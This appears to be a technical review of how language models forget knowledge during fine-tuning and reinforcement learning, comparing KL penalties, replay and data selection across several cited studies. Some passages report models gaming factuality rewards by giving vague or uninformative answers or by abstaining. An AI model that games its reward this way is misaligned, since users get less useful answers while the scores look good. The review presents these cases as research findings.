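Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, analysed forgetting mathematically in a transformer with a single layer. They concluded that regularisation slows the loss of old facts without preventing it, while replay changes where training ends up. By regularisation they mean a penalty on the weights,

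(k/2) · Σ w_i · (θ_i − θ_i*)²,

where θ_i* is a weight's value before the new training, w_i is its estimated importance and k sets the strength of the penalty. EWC is a penalty of this kind.

A single weight shows where the argument could hold. If the loss on new data is (a/2) · (θ − θ_new)², adding the penalty moves its minimum to

θ = (a · θ_new + k · w · θ*) / (a + k · w).

When w is close to zero, the weight ends near θ_new for any reasonable k, but when w is large, it ends nearer the old value. Wang and colleagues argue that preserving the facts linked to a token would require all the weights connected with that token to be important, which they consider unrealistic for a model that stores many facts. Their conclusion therefore depends on this assumption as well as on the algebra.

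Replay changes what the model is learning to predict. If new text makes up a share α of the data, the answer distribution that training approaches for each token is

(1 − α) · old answers + α · new answers,

so old answers keep some probability however long training lasts. A forward KL penalty has a similar effect, because the minimum given earlier is the same kind of mixture, with α = 1/(1 + λ). The negative conclusion about weight penalties therefore doesn't carry over to a forward KL penalty on outputs.

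Wang and colleagues tested their analysis on small multi-layer models, which they trained first on invented biographies of 100,000 people and then on those of 20,000 others. EWC slowed the forgetting but did not improve the final accuracy on the original people, whereas Kaplan and colleagues found that EWC gave a modest benefit.

The coverage of the replayed data mattered as well as its quantity. Replaying one biography of every original person preserved more than replaying two biographies of half of them. Both probably matter for the reference samples in a KL penalty too.

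When the original text is unavailable, the pre-trained model can generate a substitute. Riemer and colleagues tried this and found the generated text too uniform to help. Wang and colleagues developed a method called STOC, which prompts the model with fragments of the new data that received high attention scores. After pre-training, Pythia-160M predicted the first token of about 95 percent of the original facts. When generated text made up half the data, it kept 55.9 percent with STOC, compared with 21.0 percent with an older method of generating replay text. When generated text made up a tenth of the data, it kept only 22.0 percent with STOC, which suggests that a small share of generated text does little to preserve facts, at least in a model this small.

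### Choosing training data that the model already knows

If new facts cause the forgetting, a developer can also remove them from the training data. In the factual experiment, this preserved the held-out facts better than the KL penalty did, but the model learned nothing new and lost some of its WeaklyKnown facts.

Becker and colleagues compared several ways of doing this with real conversations. FLAME replaces the human-written responses with the base model's own. UNIT_cut keeps the original responses but deletes claims that the model considers improbable. Evidence Rewrite starts from the model's own responses and keeps the claims that Wikipedia supports.

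Recall Rewrite, the method behind the biography results in the first section, turns each claim in the original response into five questions and samples two answers to each question from the base model. It keeps the claim if at least two questions get a supporting answer and at most two get a contradicting one. For Qwen 3 4B, 79.4 percent of the factual claims passed.

The table shows results on WildHalu, a benchmark in which models describe 500 real people, places and other subjects. The last column gives the average score on four tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions.

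| Training data | Supported share of claims | Supported claims | Refusals | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 76.6% | 8,059 | 2 | 69.8 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 7,882 | 6 | 69.4 |
| UNIT_cut | 81.2% | 8,111 | 0 | 68.5 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 7,842 | 1 | 68.2 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 6,157 | 55 | 68.9 |

Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims, but the model made fewer supported claims and refused more often, as it did on biographies. UNIT_cut better suits a developer who wants the model to keep stating what it knows. It raised the supported share by 4.6 points without reducing the number of supported claims. On biographies, it raised the share by 9.1 points, to 45.1 percent, and the number of supported claims barely changed.

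To test whether unfamiliar claims were responsible, Becker and colleagues varied the proportion of known claims in the training responses while keeping the prompts and the number of training refusals fixed. On biographies, the share of the model's claims that were supported was 39.1 percent when none of the training claims were known, 39.5 percent when half were and 51.8 percent when all were. The model's refusals rose from 4 to 13 to 214. Almost all the improvement therefore came in the last step, along with most of the increase in refusals. This suggests that removing unfamiliar claims may work partly by teaching the model to answer only when it knows something, a pattern that would be harder to learn from a mixture of known and unknown claims.

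None of these methods changed general ability much. Recall Rewrite lowered the instruction-following score by 3.2 points because the model refused 30 of the 541 prompts, most of them requests for creative writing. These tests don't compare the model's answers with its earlier ones, so they don't measure factual forgetting.

Selecting data takes more preparation before training than using a KL penalty, since Recall Rewrite requires a second language model to write questions, judge answers and edit responses. Data selection suits a developer who wants to teach behaviour, while a KL penalty can also be used when the developer wants to teach new facts. The two methods can be combined, as Kaplan and colleagues do to some extent by preparing their reference model on known facts alone.

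## KL penalties in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty usually applies only to the model's own responses to the training prompts. In an early experiment at OpenAI, the penalty did not fully restore reading skills that training had damaged.

### A stronger penalty or more pretraining text

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by human labellers and kept a copy, π_SFT, as the reference model. They then trained a reward model on labellers' rankings of responses and used reinforcement learning to maximise the average of

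r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) + γ · ln π(z),

where x is a customer's prompt, y is the model's response and z is a passage of pretraining text. The middle term is the k1 estimate of reverse KL, placed in the reward. The last term is a form of replay, with γ as its weight.

Without the last term, training lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP, two tests in which a model answers questions about a passage. Raising β substantially reduced the reward and never fully restored these scores. Including pretraining text with a suitable γ reversed the declines and reduced the reward only slightly. Raising β too far also lowered human ratings, which were best when β was about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

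The choice of prompts may explain much of this result. Only about 18 percent of customers' requests involved classification or question answering, while 57 percent asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, so the KL penalty rarely applied to tasks like those in SQuAD and DROP. Pretraining text covers a much wider range, but replaying it also trains the model to match the documents instead of the reference model. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from coverage alone.

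SQuAD and DROP questions come with a passage, so they test reading more than recall. On TruthfulQA, human judges found small but significant gains over GPT-3 for most of the reinforcement-trained models. The exception was the smallest model trained with pretraining text, at 1.3 billion parameters. It did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size, so restoring general skills evidently doesn't guarantee more truthful answers.

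### How an imperfect reference holds back correct answers

A KL penalty can also prevent a model from getting better at questions it usually answers wrongly. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0, and let q be the reference model's total probability of answering correctly. Under the reverse-KL optimum derived earlier, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). The probability of a correct answer is then

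Z = q · e^(1/β) / ( q · e^(1/β) + 1 − q ).

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by researchers at the technology company Meituan and Nanyang Technological University, derives this and the matching result for forward KL:

Z = [ 1 − β + √( (1 − β)² + 4βq ) ] / 2.

The table applies both formulas to a fact the reference model often gets right and one it almost always gets wrong.

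| Reference probability of a correct answer | β | Optimum with reverse KL | Optimum with forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.760 | 0.711 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.510 |
| 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.932 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.901 |

With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.5, reverse KL keeps the rare answer's probability at about 7 percent, although the reward always favours that answer. At β = 0.1, its probability rises to 99.6 percent. Forward KL gives the rare answer more probability than reverse KL does at β = 0.5 but less at β = 0.1, where wrong answers keep nearly a tenth of the probability.

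Many developers use much smaller coefficients. At β = 0.001, reverse KL allows the odds of a rewarded answer to grow by a factor of e^1000, so the optimal probability is practically 1 for any such answer the model could conceivably give. These numbers apply only roughly to GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group of responses. If such a weak penalty slows learning, it probably does so by affecting individual training steps, since it hardly changes the optimum.

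Reaching the optimum also requires training to find the correct answer. In groups of eight sampled responses to a prompt, an answer with probability 0.30 appears at least once in 94 percent of groups, but one with probability 0.01 appears in only 8 percent. Weakly known facts are therefore hard to reinforce even without a KL penalty.

### Splitting the divergence by correctness

The Meituan and Nanyang team proposed a penalty called Correctness-Conditioned KL (CoKL), which ignores the model's wrong answers. A program, the verifier, first labels each response correct or incorrect. Let Z be the tuned model's total probability of a correct response, and let π⁺ and π⁻ be its distributions over correct and incorrect responses, each rescaled to sum to one. For a correct response, π(y) = Z · π⁺(y), so its log ratio splits into a part for Z and a part for π⁺. Incorrect responses split the same way,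 which gives

forward KL = [ Z_ref · ln( Z_ref / Z ) + (1 − Z_ref) · ln( (1 − Z_ref) / (1 − Z) ) ]
+ Z_ref · KL( π_ref⁺ ‖ π⁺ )
+ (1 − Z_ref) · KL( π_ref⁻ ‖ π⁻ ).

The first line measures the change in how often the model is right. The second compares the mix of correct responses, and the third compares the mix of mistakes. CoKL keeps only KL(π_ref⁺ ‖ π⁺), so a model can move probability from wrong answers to right ones without penalty.

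To show how this works, the Australian example needs two wordings of the correct answer. Suppose the reference model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.42, "It is Canberra" 0.28, "Sydney" 0.25 and "Melbourne" 0.05. In the same order, the improved model in the table gives 0.57, 0.38, 0.04 and 0.01. The damaged model gives 0.30, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.05, and the reworded one gives 0.69, 0.01, 0.25 and 0.05.

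| Tuned model | How often it is right | Mix of correct responses | Mix of mistakes | Forward KL | CoKL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved | 0.324 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Damaged | 0.082 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.089 | 0 |
| Reworded | 0 | 0.725 | 0 | 0.725 | 1.035 |

CoKL penalises only the reworded model, which is right exactly as often as before. It does not penalise the improved model, which an ordinary forward KL penalises more than the damaged one, but it does not penalise the damaged model either. Penalising the reworded model makes more sense in mathematics, because different correct responses may use different methods, and a model that keeps only one of them may have lost a useful skill.

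A related baseline uses KL(π_ref⁺ ‖ π), which compares the reference model's distribution over correct responses with the tuned model's full distribution. It equals the CoKL penalty minus ln Z, so it also rises when the tuned model is right less often. When a fact has only one correct response, this baseline penalty becomes the ordinary loss on that response, while the CoKL penalty is zero.

### How CoKL training works

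The team trained Qwen3 models on mathematics for 200 steps and froze a copy of each as the reference model. They then trained the models on general chat, using a separate reward model to score the responses. The aim was for the models to learn chat without losing their mathematical ability.

Before the chat stage, the reference model wrote eight responses to each of 512 mathematics problems. The team discarded any problem without a correct response and stored the rest. Each training step combined 64 chat prompts with eight stored problems, and the current model wrote eight new responses to each problem. Training maximised the chat reward with GRPO and applied CoKL only to the mathematics problems, with a coefficient of 1.

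The CoKL gradient raises the probability of the reference model's stored correct responses and lowers the probability of the current model's new correct responses. These two effects cancel on average when both models have the same mix of correct responses. Otherwise, they move the current model's mix back towards the reference model's.

If none of the eight new responses is correct, the step has nothing to lower and only raises the probability of the stored correct responses. The chance of this is (1 − Z)^8, which is higher when the model is rarely correct, so a struggling model gets some extra help. None of the eight was correct in 16.1 percent of groups for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 12.7 percent for the 1.7-billion one and 3.2 percent for the 4-billion one.

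CoKL needs additional generated text, and mathematical responses tend to be long. For the smallest model, the first training step took 323 seconds with CoKL, 310 with an ordinary forward KL penalty and 205 with no penalty.

### Retention by model size

The table gives average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems and the average chat reward, both before rescaling. The "correct-only" row uses the baseline that includes −ln Z.

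| Training | 0.6B: maths | 0.6B: chat | 1.7B: maths | 1.7B: chat | 4B: maths | 4B: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 | −12.9 | 58.6 | −8.9 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
| No KL penalty | 4.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| Reverse KL | 34.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 23.6 | 37.3 |
| Forward KL | 35.8 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct-only forward KL | 36.8 | 69.3 | 52.2 | 36.7 | 62.2 | 51.1 |
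| CoKL | 36.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 51.3 |

Without a penalty, the smallest model lost 91 percent of its accuracy in mathematics, the middle one 40 percent and the largest 20 percent. Riemer and colleagues found the opposite in supervised fine-tuning, where larger models forgot more. The smallest model here also trained on chat for longer than the others (800 steps rather than 600), so size may not be the only cause.

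CoKL prevented about three quarters of the drop in scores in the two smaller models but less than half in the largest. On OlympiadBench, the hardest of the three sets, the largest model fell from 57.6 to 39.0 percent without a penalty and to 41.0 percent with CoKL.

The CoKL paper emphasises an overall score that averages rescaled mathematics and chat results, and CoKL scores highest at every model size. Before rescaling, CoKL barely improves retention over the other two forward-KL methods. The three differ by at most one point in mathematics, and CoKL is best only for the middle model. It has a clearer advantage in learning chat, especially with the smallest model. The same kind of reward model both guided the training and measured this gain, but a separate judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the reward model's preference in 74.8 percent of the pairs it ranked.

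The comparison between forward and reverse KL is less reliable. The team chose coefficients of 1 for forward KL and 0.001 for reverse KL after trying several values on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, then used those two coefficients at every model size. The largest model did far worse in mathematics with reverse KL than without a penalty. A penalty that worked as intended should not cause this, so the coefficient or the training may have been unsuitable for that model.

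The experiment also doesn't test the claim that ordinary KL holds back correct answers. That claim is about prompts that receive both the reward and the penalty. Here, the reward applied only to chat and the penalty only to mathematics, so CoKL's advantage must come from something else, such as less interference through shared weights.

### Whether CoKL could protect facts

CoKL requires a verifier. A program can check mathematical answers and short factual answers against an answer key, though the exact matching used by Gekhman and colleagues wrongly rejected some paraphrases. Long answers are harder to verify because a biography, for example, may contain one error among thirty correct claims. If the verifier accepts a false answer, CoKL will help preserve it.

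It also requires prompts that cover whatever the developer wants to keep. The stored problems came from the mathematics training set and all three retention tests were mathematical, so the results don't show whether the method works for coding, history or other subjects without stored prompts. Discarding problems with no correct response narrows the coverage further and would leave weakly known facts with little direct protection. A fact with a reference probability of 0.01 would have a 92 percent chance of being excluded after eight attempts, compared with 6 percent for a fact at 0.30.

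CoKL may act too late to preserve even a well-covered fact. When only one response counts as correct, the two parts of the CoKL gradient cancel unless all eight new responses are wrong. If Canberra's probability is 0.70, all eight are wrong in fewer than one in 10,000 groups. This rises to 6 percent of groups at a probability of 0.30 and 43 percent at 0.10, when the model has already lost most of its probability on the correct answer.

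The team tried adding a term that raises the probability of correct responses when the model is right less often than the reference. The term made little difference to mathematics scores and lowered the chat reward at all three sizes. They conclude that forgetting in their tests came more from changes in the mix of correct responses than from all correct responses becoming proportionally less likely. The mix can't change for a fact that has only one correct response, so a developer who wants to preserve such facts would do better with the correct-only penalty or ordinary training on the right answers.

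### A modest effect in visual learning

In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed the standard KL term to see how much it mattered. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B to recognise 200 kinds of object in ten stages, each introducing 20 new kinds with five labelled pictures per kind. The model could not revisit pictures from earlier stages. They also trained the 7-billion-parameter version in five stages to locate objects in photographs from the COCO dataset.

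Forgetting is the average drop from the model's best score on each earlier stage to its final score on that stage. Recognition scores are percentages of correct answers, and COCO scores are average precision, which also measures how well the model places boxes around objects.

| Training | Recognition: final score | Recognition: forgetting | COCO: final score | COCO: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
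| GRPO without KL | 73.6 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 8.2 |
| GRPO with KL | 74.7 | 20.0 | 14.6 | 6.7 |
| Retention method without KL | 84.4 | 6.1 | 17.9 | 2.7 |
| Retention method with KL | 85.9 | 4.7 | 19.3 | 1.4 |

The standard penalty reduced forgetting by 2.9 points on recognition and 1.5 on COCO. GRPO's recognition results varied by more than four points between runs, so the 2.9-point difference could be due to chance, although the penalty helped slightly in all four comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning on the recognition task caused 39.8 points of forgetting, about twice as much as GRPO with the penalty. Most of GRPO's advantage therefore came from something other than the KL term, probably training on the model's own responses.

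The retention method includes the change from the previous stage's model in the reward. For each response, it averages ln(π/π_previous) over the tokens, sets any negative average to zero, and adds 0.5 · exp(−20 · average) to the task reward. Two correct responses with averages of 0.01 and 0.05 nats per token would earn extra rewards of 0.41 and 0.18, so training favours the one closer to the earlier model. The method also smooths the scale of the rewards between stages. Without this smoothing, the extra reward still cut forgetting in recognition from 20.0 to 8.4 points, so it accounted for most of the improvement.

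Lou and colleagues explain this by noting that a KL penalty in the loss can't change how GRPO ranks equally correct responses. How strongly each term affects training may also matter. When all the responses in a group are correct, the task reward doesn't favour any of them. GRPO then divides the small differences in the extra reward by the spread within the group, which can turn them into a strong training signal. The experiment switched the ordinary KL penalty on and off but didn't vary its coefficient, so a stronger penalty might have done better.

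Using the previous stage's model as the reference also led to less forgetting than using the original pretrained model (4.7 points compared with 9.4). The pretrained model had not been trained on the earlier stages, so staying close to it could not directly preserve what was learned in them. The experiment measured only what the model learned during the stages, so it doesn't show which reference would better protect facts from pretraining.

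### Why some recipes leave the penalty out

Some methods for training reasoning models remove the KL penalty to encourage exploration. The CoKL paper cites two, DAPO (Yu et al.) and SimpleTIR (Xue et al.). A reverse KL penalty discourages a model from writing much longer solutions than its reference model would, or checking its work in ways the reference rarely does, and a reasoning model may need to do either.

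Guarding against a flawed reward model also matters less in this setting, because a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem is much harder to exploit, though it doesn't check the reasoning. Leaving out the penalty saves the computation of running a reference model on every response.

None of these reasons implies that the model keeps its other abilities. Lou and colleagues' results suggest that removing a weak penalty may do little harm, while the smallest model in the CoKL experiments lost nearly all its mathematical ability without a penalty. The two sets of experiments differ in many ways, but the CoKL experiments involved a complete change of subject and a learned reward, so training was more able to change unrelated behaviour. Dropping the penalty is easier to justify when a developer cares mainly about the skill that earns the reward.

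### Rewards for factual accuracy

Reinforcement learning can also reward the model for making no factual errors. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave each response a reward of 1 if it did not contradict a set of web pages and 0 if it did. They call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward. The training prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, the team saved up to ten relevant web pages in advance. Qwen3-32B compared each new response with the eight most relevant passages from those pages.

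A response such as "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also earns 1. Without the KL penalty, a model could earn a perfect score by never answering. At the reverse-KL optimum, responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model. Suppose the reference model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the right answer, 0.02 to "I don't know" and 0.68 to wrong answers. If training removes the wrong answers, the right answer rises to 0.94 and the abstention to 0.06. For a less familiar fact, where the right answer starts at 0.01 and the abstention at the same 0.02, the right answer rises to 0.33 and the abstention to 0.67. The model therefore abstains mainly on questions it seldom got right before training, provided that it sometimes abstained then.

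The reward also favours short responses, even if nobody intended that, because each added claim is another chance for an error. If each claim has an independent 90 percent chance of being correct, a response with five claims is free of errors 59 percent of the time, while one with thirty claims is free of errors only 4 percent of the time.

The team trained Qwen3 8B and 4B with GRPO. They describe the penalty as reverse KL but use GRPO's usual k3 estimate in the loss, so according to Tang and Munos's analysis, the gradient is that of forward KL at each token. The next table gives the 8B results. The long-form hallucination rate is the share of incorrect claims in biographies and other descriptions. The short-form rate is the share of questions answered wrongly when the model is allowed to abstain.

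| Training | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Supervised, on the most factual responses | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO, with factuality pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reward for general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Reward for the share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
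| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The binary reward reduced hallucination the most and kept the general average slightly above its starting value. The 4B model showed a similar pattern. Its long-form hallucination rate fell from 66.2 to 37.7 percent and its short-form rate from 68.7 to 41.9 percent, while its general average fell from 58.7 to 58.2. GPT-4.1 models, rather than the Qwen model that supplied the reward, judged the open-ended factual answers, so the gains are less likely to reflect one judge's preferences.

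Rewarding the share of supported claims nearly matched the binary reward on long responses but cut the 8B model's AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. Chen and colleagues found that the model trained this way tended to write vague statements that were easy to support. Both kinds of training used GRPO with a KL penalty, so the penalty alone did not prevent the drop in the AlpacaEval score.

### Abstaining without forgetting

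Earlier methods often left it unclear whether a model had forgotten a fact or had become unwilling to state it. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking each question twice, once allowing the model to say "I don't know" and once telling it to give its best guess. PopQA contains short questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure, and GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice science questions. Some of the percentages below are calculated from the paper's error rates and its accuracy on attempted questions.

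| Qwen3 8B | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, abstention allowed | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Abstained | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |
| Correct, abstention allowed | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| Correct, best guess required | 20.2% | 20.6% | 48.2% | 48.8% |

After training, the model gave fewer correct answers when it could abstain, but its accuracy rose slightly when it had to guess. It therefore seems to have given fewer correct answers because it abstained more, not because it forgot facts. These results are totals, so the model could still have lost some facts and gained others. The accuracy of the 4B model's best guesses was unchanged on PopQA but fell from 44.2 to 42.6 percent on GPQA.

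The biographies also kept most of their correct claims, which fell only from 8.8 to 8.6 on average, while the total number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6. This compares well with the supervised and DPO methods in earlier sections, which often raised the share of correct claims but lost a substantial number of them.

The team also varied the KL coefficient. At 0.001, the model earned the reward with very short, uninformative responses, and its AlpacaEval score dropped. At 0.003, it remained informative and still hallucinated less than before. This was presumably the 4B model, because the main experiments used 0.003 for it and 0.001 for the 8B model, which kept its AlpacaEval score. The safe coefficient may therefore differ between models of the same family.

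This ablation shows that the penalty can keep a model from avoiding errors by saying too little. It compares hallucination with AlpacaEval scores, so it doesn't show that the penalty preserved the best-guess answers. The general results also depend partly on early stopping, because the team ended training if the score on any general test fell by more than 10 percent. A developer who used the same reward and KL coefficient without monitoring those tests might not get the same results.

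## Whether distance from the reference model predicts forgetting

A KL penalty protects a model's knowledge only if models that stay closer to the reference also forget less. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) goes further and claims that the KL divergence on the new task's prompts predicts how much a model forgets elsewhere, whatever the training method. If that were true, developers could estimate forgetting without testing old skills. Later experiments support a general link between distance and forgetting, but not such a precise prediction.

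### Supervised and reinforcement learning at equal accuracy

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task, they trained some models by supervised fine-tuning on example solutions and others with GRPO, which rewarded only success and used no KL penalty. They measured forgetting in the language models as the drop in performance on six general benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA.

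Longer training or a higher learning rate usually increases both learning and forgetting, so comparing one run per method would show little. The team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best old-task scores at each level of new-task accuracy. As new-task accuracy rose, old-task scores stayed nearly flat with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. The fall was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with substantial drops on old ones. The trade-off on chemistry was much the same for models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

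The supervised models trained on mathematics solutions by DeepSeek R1 and chemistry solutions by GPT-4o, so they had to imitate another model's style as well as learn the task. The size of the gap probably depends on which model wrote the solutions.

### A controlled test with handwritten digits

The team used a small image classifier so that they could run hundreds of experiments to completion. Any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of an even digit, and any odd digit for a picture of an odd one, so many different output distributions were perfectly accurate. The team first trained the classifier on 500 pictures of digits and 500 of clothing. They then trained it on digits alone while measuring how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

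Suppose the starting network gives each even digit a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02 for a picture of a 4. The table compares three sets of training labels the team used.

| Labels for even digits | Distribution after a perfect fit | Reverse KL from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1.00 on one digit | 1.715 |
| 0 or 4 at random | 0.50 on each of two digits | 1.022 |
| The starting distribution without its wrong answers | 0.20 on each of five digits | 0.105 |

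All three score 100 percent, but the last moves the network far less. Shenfeld and colleagues call it the oracle because it is the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the starting one. Supervised training on oracle labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore came from the distribution it reached, and supervised training could reach a better one with the right labels.

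Across all the methods, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against forward KL on the digit pictures. A quadratic fit accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93, so these results give little reason to prefer one direction of KL over the other. R² was only 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of change in the network's weights and 0.52 to 0.55 for change in its internal activations.

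For the language models, R² was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. Even the strong fit doesn't prove that KL causes forgetting, because a higher learning rate can increase both. In the digit experiment, training steps with larger KL changes also tended to move the model in a direction that worsened clothing recognition. This makes a direct connection more plausible, but the team has no explanation for why changing the model's behaviour on one task should make it worse at another.

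### Why training on a model's own responses keeps it close

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, GRPO trains the model on its own responses and pushes it away from incorrect ones. To separate these two effects, the team compared four methods on the chemistry questions.

| Source of responses | Correct responses only | Correct and incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | Reinforce with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
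| Other models or written data | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

Both methods in the top row forgot less and stayed closer to the starting model in KL divergence at the same accuracy. SimPO, a contrastive method, behaved much like supervised fine-tuning. So, at least on this task, lowering the probability of wrong text was not enough to keep the model close to where it started.

A short calculation shows why a model's own responses help. Let S be the set of correct responses and π(S) their total probability. Sampling from the model and discarding the wrong responses leaves the distribution π(y)/π(S), written π(·|S). For any distribution q that contains only correct responses,

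KL(q ‖ π) = KL(q ‖ π(·|S)) − ln π(S).

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero when q equals π(·|S). Discarding wrong responses therefore gives the nearest perfectly accurate distribution in reverse KL. A step of reinforcement learning moves the model towards that distribution, and the next step does the same from the updated model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, repeating these steps leads to the perfectly accurate model with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model.

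They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet those conditions. The proof also concerns distance on the new task, so only the experiments support the link to forgetting.

The argument is weaker for simple facts. If "Canberra" is the only correct response to a question, there is only one perfectly accurate distribution, and every method that reaches it has moved equally far from the reference model on that question. Reinforcement learning can find a nearer solution only when several responses are correct, as when a mathematics problem can be solved in different ways.

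### A weaker correlation on new documents

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested whether distance from the reference model predicts forgetting when models learn facts from documents. They used two datasets, KUP, which has 5,000 invented news passages that contradict the models' existing knowledge, and BioASQ, which has 3,226 biomedical documents. For each model and dataset, they correlated the average KL per token on the training text with the drop in two skills, using six tuned models for each correlation.

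| Model | Training documents | Instruction following (IFEval) | Mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | KUP | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BioASQ | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | KUP | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

On KUP, the correlations between divergence and forgetting were positive but modest. On BioASQ, three of the four were negative. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the 5 percent level, and none of these does. The results don't confirm the strong relationship that Shenfeld and colleagues reported, but there are too few points to refute it.

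There was also less forgetting to predict with BioASQ. Ordinary fine-tuning on KUP lowered Llama's instruction-following score from 85.3 to 68.1 percent, while fine-tuning on BioASQ left it unchanged. Another difficulty is that KL on the training documents should rise as a model learns their contents, so part of the measured distance is intended.

Forgetting was also uneven across skills, and a single KL value for the whole model can't be used to predict which ones will suffer. When Qwen 2.5 7B learned from KUP by ordinary fine-tuning, it lost 25.4 points in mathematics but only 4.6 on MMLU-Pro and 1.9 on GPQA, the two academic tests. The skills that suffered most were generally those that had improved most during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Across seven tests, the earlier gain and the later loss had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.98 for three models and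 0.56 for the fourth.

Padmanabhan and colleagues used KL more successfully to teach the new facts. In their method, DiSC, a frozen copy of the model reads the start of a document and predicts a later sentence. The model in training predicts the same sentence without seeing the start, and the loss is the forward KL between the two sets of predictions. The model can match the frozen copy only by learning what the start of the document contained. Qwen 2.5 7B's score on questions about KUP rose from 15.5 to 44.2 percent, while its mathematics score fell by 5.5 points. Ordinary fine-tuning at its best learning rate for KUP reached 40.9 percent. In this case the frozen copy supplied both the new information and the model's usual way of writing.

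### Distance on the old task

In Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, the objection is to where the distance is measured. The usual KL penalty covers the new task's prompts, but forgetting is a change in responses to old ones. The team proved a limit on forgetting that uses the old prompts:

|change in average reward on the old task| ≤ B · √( H · D / 2 ).

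B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, and H is the maximum length of a response in tokens. D is the average forward KL per token, measured on old-task prompts and text that the earlier model generates.

The proof has three steps. The average reward can change by at most B times the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality, applied earlier to single answers, limits that distance to √(KL/2). The KL for a whole response is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, which gives H · D.

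KL on new-task prompts can replace D only if those prompts also cover the old task. Suppose questions about capital cities make up 1 percent of the prompts, and the average KL over all prompts is 0.001 nats. KL is never negative, so the average KL on the capital-city questions can be at most 0.1 nats.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about images, on five tasks in succession: medical images, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets that the model was unlikely to have seen in pre-training. GSPO is a variant of GRPO without a KL term, and CPO is their own method.

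| Training | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy at the end | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO without KL | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GRPO with KL on the current task | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 |

Reinforcement learning does cause forgetting. After training on all five tasks with plain GRPO, the model scored 15.3 percent on navigation, down from 20.8 percent before any training. But supervised fine-tuning caused a drop about twice as large, which agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison.

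The team concludes from three model sizes that a KL penalty on the new task reduces learning without reliably improving retention. For this model, however, the penalty raised final accuracy by 3.7 points and reduced the drop by 4.4 points. New-task KL seems able to reduce forgetting, but not reliably.

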